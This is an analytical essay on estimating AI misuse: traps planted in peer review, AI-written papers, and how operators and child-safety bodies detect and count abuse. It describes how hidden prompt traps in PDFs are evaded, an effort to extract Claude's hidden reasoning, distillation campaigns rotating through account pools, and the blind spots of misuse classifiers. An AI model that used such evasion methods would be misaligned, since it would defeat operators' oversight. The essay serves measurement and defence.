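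The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model. The conference rejected 497 papers because a reviewer responsible for them was among the 506.

A trap like this catches a reviewer who gives the PDF to a model and pastes the answer into the review form. It misses anyone who describes the paper to the model in their own words, rewrites the answer, or notices the odd phrases and deletes them. Some models also ignored the instruction, although most followed it more than 80% of the time in tests. The trap was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period. All of these problems lower the count and almost nothing can inflate it, so 795 is a minimum. Dividing it by 80% suggests about 1,000 reports from careless reviewers, but this doesn't include careful reviewers who used a model.

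Agarwal and colleagues describe the 795 reviews as about 1% of the total. This understates the rate of rule-breaking, because the total includes reviews under Policy B. If half of all reviews were under Policy A, the rate among them would be about 2%. That rate would still be a poor guide to other reviewers, since people who accept a ban are probably less inclined to use a model in the first place.

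Traps also become less useful as more people learn to look for them, so a lower count next year would not show that reviewers had become more honest. Critics quoted in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) object that traps put too much blame on reviewers and do not address the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, defends the traps as workable and says researchers overwhelmingly supported the effort.

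### Why the estimates differ

| Method | Texts | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess vocabulary (Kobak and colleagues) | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Abstracts a model touched | At least 13.5% |
| Tighter bound (Holzwarth and colleagues) | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Abstracts a model touched | 31% |
| Tighter bound (Holzwarth and colleagues) | Biomedical abstracts, December 2025 | Abstracts a model touched | 68% |
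| Tighter bound (Holzwarth and colleagues) | Full biomedical papers, December 2025 | Papers a model touched anywhere | 89% |
| Mixture (Liang and colleagues) | Computer science abstracts, September 2024 | Sentences a model substantially modified | 22.5% |
| Mixture (Liang and colleagues) | ICLR 2024 reviews | Sentences a model substantially modified | 10.6% |
| Classifier (Emi) | ICLR 2026 reviews | Reviews a model wrote entirely | 21% |
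| Trap (Agarwal and colleagues) | ICML 2026 reviews | Careless breaches of a ban | About 1% |

Some of the gaps between estimates arise because they define AI use differently. If a model rewrote two of the ten sentences in every abstract, mixture estimation would give 20% and a perfect count of affected abstracts would give 100%. The date matters too, since the estimate for biomedical abstracts more than doubled between 2024 and the end of 2025.

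The difference between 21% of reviews at ICLR and 1% at ICML has several causes that nobody can separate with the published data. ICLR allowed some use of models, while the ICML count covers only reviewers who had agreed to use none. The ICML trap also missed an unknown number of breaches. Breaches would make up 5% of all ICML reviews if it caught one in five, and 20% if it caught one in twenty.

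For papers, surveys provide a check that doesn't rely on word counts. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents used language models to help with writing. This is close to their own estimate of 77% for full papers in 2025. People who use AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it, though others may hide their use. A different vocabulary method, which Holzwarth and colleagues consider biased downwards, gave 57% for the same year. By the end of 2025, language models were therefore probably used in writing most new biomedical papers, but the evidence that the share reached nine in ten is much weaker.

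### When people and models change their vocabulary

The vocabulary methods assume that people would have kept writing much as before. But researchers now read a lot of model-written text and may pick up its favourite words. Holzwarth and colleagues cite some evidence that this has happened in speech. If it has happened in papers, people writing without a model use these words more often than forecast, and even Kobak and colleagues' "at least 13.5%" could be too high. They expect people's habits to change much more slowly than model use spreads. That argument was reasonable for 2024 but becomes weaker every year. It is also now hard to collect a large sample of recent papers whose authors certainly used no model.

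Some authors avoid words such as "delve" because readers now associate them with ChatGPT. This makes the estimates too low, but a lower bound is still valid.

Models also change. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts that predate ChatGPT. They trained classifiers on the results and set each one to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. Classifiers caught nearly all of the rewrites by the version they were trained on.

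Classifiers trained only on text from a company's earlier model versions still caught at least 85% of rewrites by 18 of the 20 newer versions. They caught only 27% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. The detector Pangram, which flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, also missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

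If many authors switched to such a model, a count from an outdated classifier would drop sharply even though just as many people were using AI. Retraining helps only partly. A single classifier trained on all 23 versions still missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Running 23 separate classifiers and flagging any abstract that at least one marked as AI-written solved that problem, but wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts.

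### Using a model and breaking a rule

The estimates for papers don't separate permitted AI use from forbidden use. Researchers He and Bu looked at the AI rules of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 allowed authors to use AI if they disclosed it, 2 allowed it without disclosure, and 27 banned it. He and Bu found no policy for the other 1,529. AI writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

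In the first quarter of 2025, only 0.43% of papers disclosed AI help, and He and Bu calculate that for each paper that disclosed it, about 40 showed statistical signs of it. Almost all AI writing is therefore undisclosed, at least to readers, but not all of it is necessarily misconduct. Some journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form, which He and Bu could not see. Authors may also believe that a rule about "AI use" does not cover using AI to correct their grammar.

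The same use of AI in a review can be allowed or forbidden depending on the conference's rules. A reviewer who had a model polish their wording would have broken ICML's Policy A but complied with its Policy B, and would have complied with ICLR's rules only if they disclosed it. The ICLR organisers ran two classifiers on all 76,139 reviews and told the senior reviewers in charge of each paper which reviews both classifiers had labelled as entirely AI-generated. The organisers asked the senior reviewers to treat the label as one possible sign of a poor review, not as proof that anyone had broken a rule.

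## Undetected misuse of a hosted AI service

Only the operator of a hosted AI service can run a classifier on its users' conversations, whereas anyone can run one on published papers. Outsiders depend on what the operator chooses to publish, and most of that concerns misuse it has already caught. The operator can learn more by measuring how often its classifiers are wrong and reading conversations they never flagged.

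### What operators publish

Anthropic's published totals of banned accounts cover every kind of breach, and bans for serious misuse are much rarer. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. Even if all of those bans fell in the second half of 2025, they would be less than 0.06% of the 1.45 million in that half-year. (The 832 may not include every such ban.)

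OpenAI counts networks, which are groups of accounts that work together. It disrupted and reported more than 40 of them between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A network can have a few accounts or thousands, so this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's.

The number of bans also depends on how quickly an operator finds each account. Just Security, a website on law and national security, describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent Claude accounts at once and reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. Suppose such a network always keeps 20,000 accounts open. If Anthropic takes 30 days to find each one, it will ban about 120,000 accounts in half a year. If it takes three days, it will ban 1.2 million, although the network has not grown. Ten networks like this would produce more bans than Anthropic's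 total for the first half of 2026.

Appeals give some information about wrongful bans. The figures for 2024 and 2026 come from Anthropic, and those for 2025 from No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, which collects such disclosures:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
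| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In each period there were three or four appeals for every 100 bans, but the share that succeeded roughly tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. If the users who appealed were typical of everyone it banned, the 11% success rate would mean about 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months. The real number is probably lower, since an innocent user has more reason to appeal than a spammer.

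Both companies also publish detailed case studies of a few operations, but even in these cases the company often cannot tell how much harm was done. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating service, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. OpenAI thinks the service was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but this estimate is based mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI could not verify.

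### Correcting for an imperfect detector

An operator that runs a classifier on all its traffic knows what share of conversations the classifier flags. This differs from the share that are misuse, because the classifier misses some harmful conversations and wrongly flags some harmless ones:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

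true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for medical tests and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The mixture estimates of AI-written sentences also use this algebra.

Suppose a classifier flags 0.12% of conversations. In tests, it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations and caught 60% of harmful ones. The true share of misuse is (0.12 − 0.1) ÷ (60 − 0.1), or about 0.03%. Out of a million conversations, the classifier flags 1,200, of which about 1,000 are harmless. The other 200 are 60% of the misuse, so there are about 330 cases of misuse, and the classifier missed about 130 of them.

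The result changes drastically with the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | True share of misuse | Cases per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20% | 2,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.12% | 1,170 |
| 0.10% | 0.03% | 330 |
| 0.12% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.13% | −0.02% | Impossible |

An error of 0.02 percentage points in the false positive rate can therefore decide whether there seems to be any misuse. Sensitivity matters less here, since lowering it from 60% to 30% only doubles the estimate to 0.07%. The same error in the false positive rate hardly matters when misuse is common. If the classifier flagged 12% of conversations, the estimate would be 19.9% with a false positive rate of 0.1% and 19.8% with a rate of 0.12%.

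To measure a false positive rate this small, the operator needs a very large sample of harmless conversations. With 100,000 of them, it would expect about 100 false flags, but chance could easily make that 80 or 120. The estimated share of misuse would then range from zero to 0.07%. A million conversations would narrow the range to between 0.02% and 0.04%.

Someone also has to check that the sample is harmless. If the operator used ordinary traffic, any misuse flagged in it would count as a false positive. The measured false-positive rate would be 0.12%, the same as the flagged share, and the formula would estimate zero misuse however much there was.

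Reviewers can avoid most of these difficulties by reading the flagged conversations. If they confirm that 200 of the 1,200 are misuse, the operator can divide 200 by the sensitivity of 60% without needing the false positive rate. Epoch AI likewise divides by a detection rate for smuggled chips, and its calculation has the same weakness.

### Misuse of an unfamiliar kind

An operator can measure sensitivity only on misuse it already knows about. It collects examples from past cases or asks testers to write some, and then counts how many the classifier flags. The classifier may do much worse on misuse that nobody thought to include.

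Suppose a million conversations include 300 harmful ones of a familiar kind and 400 harmful ones of an unfamiliar kind. The classifier catches 60% of the familiar kind and 5% of the unfamiliar kind, which is 180 + 20, or 200 in total, as in the earlier example. The operator would again estimate about 330 harmful conversations, but there are 700.

People who misuse a model also look for techniques that its safeguards miss. In a report published in September 2026, Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A classifier that stops most techniques in a test may therefore stop a much smaller share of later requests.

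### Reviewing random conversations

An operator can look for unfamiliar misuse by having reviewers judge randomly chosen conversations, whether or not a classifier flagged them. The US Internal Revenue Service similarly audits tax returns at random. As with those audits, reviewers may fail to recognise some of the misuse they see.

Misuse is hard to estimate mainly because it is rare. If it makes up 0.03% of conversations, a sample of 10,000 would contain three cases on average, but could easily contain one or six. A sample with none would give only an upper limit on the share. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 30 cases, enough to place the true share roughly between 0.02% and 0.04%, but reading all 100,000 conversations at one minute each would take one person almost 1,700 hours.

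Cases that the classifier missed are rarer still. In the example with 330 cases per million, 130 are among the almost one million unflagged conversations, so reviewers would have to read about 7,500 unflagged conversations to find one. They can save time by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold and fewer of the rest, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. But this helps only if missed misuse tends to score near the threshold, which is doubtful for unfamiliar kinds of misuse.

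Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly label one in 1,000 harmless conversations as misuse, a sample of 10,000 that contains three real cases will also produce about ten false ones. The operator then needs to apply the correction formula again to account for the reviewers' errors.

Some misuse does not show up in any single conversation. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on a network of dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.4 million messages. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and neither the deception nor how the studio made money was visible within an exchange. Reviewing whole accounts, or groups of similar accounts, would have worked better than reviewing random exchanges.

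### Clio

Anthropic built a system called Clio that can find such groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and sorts the conversations into clusters.
3. A model reads examples from each cluster and gives it a title and description.
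4. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which analysts can browse from broad topics down to narrow ones.

When researchers use Clio to study how people use Claude, it leaves out private details and discards clusters that come from only a few accounts. For safety work, Anthropic removes the minimum cluster size and lets a small number of staff trace results back to accounts. Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, far less than human reviewers.

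In one case, Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and removed them.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's existing classifiers. They had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, in a random sample from the consumer version of Claude. They then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The correlation was 0.71, out of a maximum of 1. The two methods mostly identified the same topics as the most concerning, with notable exceptions.

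The classifiers flagged only 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged job application advice, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

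If every conversation in the first two clusters broke the rules, the classifiers' sensitivity was 60% for one kind of misuse and 31% for the other. Using 31% instead of 60% in the earlier example would raise the estimated misuse from about 0.03% to 0.06%. However, some of the role-play may have been harmless, in which case 31% is too low. The two clusters are also examples of the classifiers doing badly, so their sensitivity to misuse in general may have been higher.

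A more basic limitation is that Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as correct. They had found the ratings reliable in tests, but misuse that both the model and the classifiers miss produces no disagreement, so it stays hidden. The results also date from 2024, and they do not show how often users got harmful answers, because Claude may refuse a request that the classifiers miss.

Clio needs many similar conversations to form a cluster, so Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a particular kind of misuse is absent.

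### Covert distillation

Distillation means training an AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of secretly doing so (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and an answer.

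That is only about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The requests also looked innocent, with a typical one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. It became suspicious only because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. Anthropic linked the accounts to particular companies through IP addresses and other data attached to the requests, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their services.

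Anthropic did not disclose when the campaigns began or how long they had run, so outsiders can't tell whether it was quick or slow to notice them. It says it caught MiniMax, the largest of the three, before the company had released the model it was training, which suggests it found the other two at a later stage. Even so, MiniMax made more than 13 million exchanges. That would take less than five days at 3 million a day, the peak rate of a later campaign, but over four months at 100,000 a day.

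CNN asked the three companies for comment, but *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports no reply. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed such accusations as lacking any actual evidence and added that many American companies have distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). When Anthropic made further accusations in September, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

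Outsiders cannot check most of Anthropic's evidence because it is private data about its users. Anthropic also had an interest in making the accusation, which it used to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical public reaction, partly because Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it used for training. This apparent hypocrisy does not make the accusation less likely to be true. Google and OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of harvesting their models' output that month, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Their accusations make it more plausible that such campaigns happened, but do not confirm the number of exchanges.

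### Counts that kept growing

Anthropic's September report attributes far more exchanges to Chinese companies than its February one:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million (May–July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May–July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
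| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, more than eleven times the February total. As with the bans, the increase could reflect more copying, better detection or both. Several counts cover very short periods. If DeepSeek had kept up its July rate for three months, it would have made almost 80 million exchanges.

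The February count for DeepSeek is hard to interpret. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argued at the time that 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much for training and were probably the work of a small team. But Anthropic may have found only part of a larger campaign.

Alibaba's campaign shows how much a count can change within months. Anthropic told two US senators in a letter dated 10 June that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Even if all of these took place in May or later, subtracting them from the September total leaves at least 122 million exchanges for the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day.

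Either the campaign grew rapidly after Anthropic discovered it, or the June count was much too low. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another, which gives some support to the first explanation. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter.

### Four channels of misuse

An operator's view of misuse depends on how people reach the model:

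| Channel | What the operator can see |
|---|---|
| The misuser's own account | The conversations, payment details and login data |
| Stolen or resold access | The conversations, but under somebody else's identity |
| Another company's application | The requests that the application passes on, but often not who made them or why |
| An open-weight model on the misuser's computer | Nothing |

Stolen access can mislead an operator about who is responsible for misuse. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals used a company's stolen key to Claude for about three weeks to attack other organisations. When access is resold, many people may share one account. Anthropic found an account that passed on tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. Banning that account counts as one ban, however many of those customers were misusing Claude.

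Resellers can also save ordinary users' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts to train its models. In this case, the operator sees only genuine questions from real users, because the misuse happens after the conversation ends.

Random samples of stored conversations, however large, also miss misuse through some applications, because some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic does not keep their conversations. The developers of a platform for life scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve used such an agreement to hide what their customers were asking. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the developers regained access within days.

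An operator's data can give a lower bound on total misuse but not an upper bound, because open-weight models have no operator. Suppose a company estimates, after every correction, that its service received 300 harmful requests from misusers' own accounts, 500 through stolen or resold access and 200 through applications. If those estimates are right, total misuse, including misuse of open-weight models, is at least 1,000 requests. The company's data would look the same whether the total was 1,100 or 100,000.

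Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the unobserved channel matters for fraud. The institute ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 text models, using tasks based on romance scams, identity theft and criminals posing as a company's chief executive. Only 5% to 7% of answers looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and almost all of these came from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The tests show which models could help a criminal most, but they did not measure which models criminals use. Many criminals may use a well-known chatbot for harmless-looking tasks such as translation.

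Misusers can also switch to other tools, so a falling count at one company doesn't necessarily mean that misuse has fallen. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The reports also mentioned AI models running on local computers. OpenAI learned of the campaign only because the user came back, and most people whose requests are refused have no reason to return.

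### Evidence from victims

Fraud harms its victims whichever model the criminal used, so victims' reports can cover open-weight models too. But a victim usually sees only the finished message and cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The UK AI Security Institute points out that even when a model was involved, reports do not always show how well existing defences worked.

An analyst who starts from victim reports therefore needs two further numbers:

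AI-assisted frauds = reported frauds × share that used AI ÷ share of victims who report

If the police receive 10,000 fraud reports, between 5% and 20% of victims report, and criminals used AI in 20% to 80% of cases, the total number of frauds involving AI could be anywhere from 10,000 to 160,000. Reports can also increase because the police have made reporting easier, even if fraud has not increased.

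Operators could help estimate the share of victims who report. The scammers behind the fake dating service had ChatGPT write status reports listing each victim's identity and how much money they still hoped to extract. If investigators checked 400 names from such lists against police records and found 20, about 5% of those victims had reported the fraud. This is a simple form of capture–recapture. Applying that rate to other victims assumes that they report as often as victims of scammers who use ChatGPT, which may be wrong if the model makes the deception more convincing.

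Victim reports and operators' data sometimes point to the same scam. OpenAI found accounts that posed as law firms and offered to recover money people had lost in earlier scams, a scheme the FBI had already warned the public about. The match makes it much more likely that the scheme reached real victims, but neither source shows how many. OpenAI's case study also shows why it is hard to define the share of fraud that "used AI". The scammers most often used ChatGPT to translate messages. Without it, they might have hired a translator or used another program and defrauded many of the same people.

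## Reports of AI-related child sexual abuse material

US law requires technology companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearing house that makes the reports available to the police. Outsiders can therefore follow this kind of misuse without relying on what each company chooses to publish. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for that year, covering all forms of child sexual exploitation.

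Since 2023, NCMEC has also counted reports with some link to generative AI. The annual figures below come from its page *Generative AI (GAI)* (revised 2026), and the half-year figures come from its *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025).

| Period | Reports with an AI link |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 |
| First half of 2024 | 6,835 |
| All of 2024 | 67,000 |
| First half of 2025 | 440,419 |
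| All of 2025, as first published | 1.5 million |
| All of 2025, revised | More than 400,000 |

The revised total for all of 2025 is smaller than the original figure for the first half of the year, because Amazon has since withdrawn more than a million reports.

### Who must report, and how matching works

American companies must report child sexual abuse material, online enticement of children and child sex trafficking once they become aware of them. But they have no legal duty to look for them, according to América TeVé's *Medidas de compañías tecnológicas dificultan lucha contra extorsión sexual de adolescentes* (2026), and the number of reports varies widely by company. Meta's platforms filed nearly 11 million reports in 2025, while Apple filed 296. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but only about 300 filed any reports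 that year, and five of them filed over three-quarters of the total.

Companies that look for child sexual abuse material often compare files with a list of known ones. Software turns each known image or video into a hash, a string of characters that identifies the file, and checks whether a new file produces the same hash. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. At the end of 2025, the list held 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had access to it.

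An exact hash changes completely if someone crops or compresses a picture. Some systems therefore use hashes that change only slightly and accept any match that is close enough. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

Matching finds only files that somebody has already identified. Newly generated pictures are not on any list of identified files, so a rise in matches is not evidence that people are generating more of them.

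### What Amazon had found

In July 2025, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them and OpenAI 75,000, according to *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* by the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn. For the next six months, news stories and a press release for a Senate bill attributed the whole increase to AI-generated material.

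A Bloomberg investigation, carried by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), then found out what Amazon's reports described. Amazon had scanned data it planned to use for training AI models, nearly all of it from outside sources. Its software compared the files with hashes of known CSAM involving real victims, and Amazon removed and reported any matches. The company said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The reports were linked to AI only because the files were in training data. At least 78% of the reports behind the New York Times story therefore did not involve newly made images.

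Most of the files Amazon reported in 2025 were not CSAM. The company scanned billions of items and reported 1,098,047 that its software had flagged. Staff later reviewed the matches and confirmed 4,376, and Amazon withdrew the other 1,093,671, or 99.6%.

The software's false positive rate must still have been very low. If Amazon scanned two billion files, the software wrongly flagged about one in 1,800. But only about two files per million were confirmed CSAM, so false matches far outnumbered real ones. The same can happen when a classifier looks for rare misuse of a chatbot.

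The 99.6% figure is Amazon's own finding. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports contained neither the files nor their hashes, so NCMEC could not have checked the figure when the reports arrived.

Amazon says it deliberately set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, it also says it warned NCMEC in 2024, when it set up this reporting channel, that the reports would lack the details investigators need, because the data came from third parties.

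NCMEC was more critical of Amazon. Fallon McNulty, who runs its reporting system, told Bloomberg that Amazon was an outlier and that nobody could act on its reports. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon had chosen not to give details, and that NCMEC had learned of the false positives only about a week before the Bloomberg story appeared. Amazon's later conduct partly supports NCMEC's complaint. In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said that it had identified web addresses for the confirmed files, where available, and given them to NCMEC. According to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), people at Amazon now check matches from the public web before the company reports them.

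NCMEC's reporting form also added to the confusion. It has a single checkbox for "Generative AI", and NCMEC had known since at least early 2025 that companies ticked it for different reasons. NCMEC replied to Pfefferkorn that it was rebuilding the system to allow more detail, but that companies decide what information to enter. In June 2026, US senator Jon Ossoff was still asking NCMEC to define "generative AI nexus" and to split the counts by company and type (Ossoff, 2026).

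### Growth without the largest reporter

Removing Amazon from the totals leaves a smaller increase, but still a large one:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports, as first published | 67,000 | 1.5 million | 22-fold |
| Without Amazon in 2025 | 67,000 | 400,000 | 6-fold |
| Without Amazon in either year | 36,000 | 400,000 | 11-fold |

The last row is the fairer comparison, but it assumes that the 67,000 reports in 2024 include all 30,759 that Amazon's AI division filed that year. If they include only some, growth was between 6-fold and 11-fold.

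McNulty told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon had come in "really, really small volumes", and Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. The first statement is hard to square with the 400,000 reports that remain. McNulty may have been thinking only of reports about training data, of which NCMEC counts about 12,000 from other companies. Pfefferkorn's conclusion is harder to judge, because it depends on what the 400,000 reports describe:

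| What the report described | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, without a text prompt | 145,000+ |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Other uses, such as chats | 3,000+ |
| Role of AI unknown | 200,000+ |

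Only the first row clearly concerns AI-generated material. The next two could include some, and AI's role is unknown in half of all the reports. The number of reports about newly made material could therefore range from 7,000 to about 380,000. The unknown group has also grown from the 133,000 NCMEC gave before the revision. The original categories, with Amazon's reports, added up to about 70,000 less than the published 1.5 million, so NCMEC may simply have moved the remainder into this row.

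Companies' labels can also undercount AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, companies marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000.

A few companies probably filed much of the non-Amazon total. OpenAI filed 75,000 AI-related reports in six months. X.AI, which makes the Grok chatbot, filed over 135,000 reports in the year, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), though it is unclear how many were AI-related. X.AI also resubmitted its past reports with more information about users. If NCMEC counted the new versions separately, the total includes some cases twice.

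### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

Trained analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, assess each report and decide whether the material is criminal under UK law. An automatic match from a company therefore enters the IWF's figures only if an analyst confirms it. The IWF's *2025 Annual Data & Insights Report* records 451,210 reports assessed in 2025, 64% of which came from the charity's own searches.

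Even these counts show very different growth rates depending on the unit. The table combines data from the annual report and IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) and *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The 2024 figures marked "about" are calculated from the published growth rates.

| AI-generated CSAM | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
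|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | About 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos | About 13 | 3,443 | Over 260-fold |
| Images | About 7,030 | 4,586 | −35% |

The IWF could truthfully have reported a rise of 14%, a rise of 154% or a fall of a third. Videos were almost absent in 2024, so even a small increase is large in percentage terms. The fall in images did not last. Analysts found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

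The IWF assessed only 6% more reports in 2025 than in 2024, while the number with AI-generated material more than doubled, so more searching overall does not explain the rise. But its analysts may have spent more of their time on sites where they expected to find AI-generated material. They also note that AI-generated images have become harder to tell from photographs, which would make the count too low.

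The IWF and NCMEC agree that the problem is growing, even without Amazon's reports. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the IWF found AI-generated material on 210 webpages in the first half of 2025, up from 42 a year earlier. That is a fivefold increase, while NCMEC's count for the same months rose 64-fold.

The NCMEC and IWF totals are not comparable, because a report to NCMEC may concern a chat, a failed attempt or a file from training data, while the IWF counts only realistic material that its analysts have confirmed. The most comparable figures are for files that staff at each organisation judged to be AI-generated, which numbered 158,000 at NCMEC over three years and about 15,000 at the IWF over two. Both figures could be correct despite the tenfold gap, because NCMEC receives files from companies with users worldwide and its figure may include many copies of the same image.

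### How search effort changes a count

The number of files that a company reports depends on how much it searches and how well:

files reported = files searched × share that is CSAM × sensitivity + false positives

Only the second factor on the right describes the problem policymakers care about. Amazon's AI division averaged 84 reports a day in 2024 and more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025, but the amount of abuse material on the web had not grown 25-fold. Now that people check matches before Amazon reports them, its count for 2026 could fall by a million even if the amount of material on the web stays the same.

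A change in the law can have the same effect. Companies' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, after Congress made such reports compulsory, according to *NCMEC* (2026), a release from Sen. Ossoff's office. Encryption reduces reports, because companies cannot scan messages they cannot read. NCMEC considers it one reason CSAM reports fell by 19% in 2024. The number of accounts that operators ban also rises and falls with the effort they put into finding them.

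The same doubt applies to early 2026 figures from Georgia. NCMEC made 202 reports of AI-generated CSAM available to the state's investigators in all of 2025 and 448 in the first three months of 2026, according to *Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI* (2026), from the senator's office. But NCMEC can send a report to a state only if it knows where the case occurred. More than 90% of X.AI's reports originally contained too little user information to act on, and the company has since added locations to most of them. Some of Georgia's increase may therefore come from reports that previously lacked a location.

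At best, such counts give a lower bound, because they miss material that companies never find or report. Telegram began reporting to NCMEC only in 2026, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home and shares nothing leaves no file for a company to find. If its staff classified the files correctly, companies and the public have sent NCMEC at least 158,000 AI-generated files since 2023. Amazon's original 1.1 million reports did not give even a lower bound, because nobody had confirmed them.

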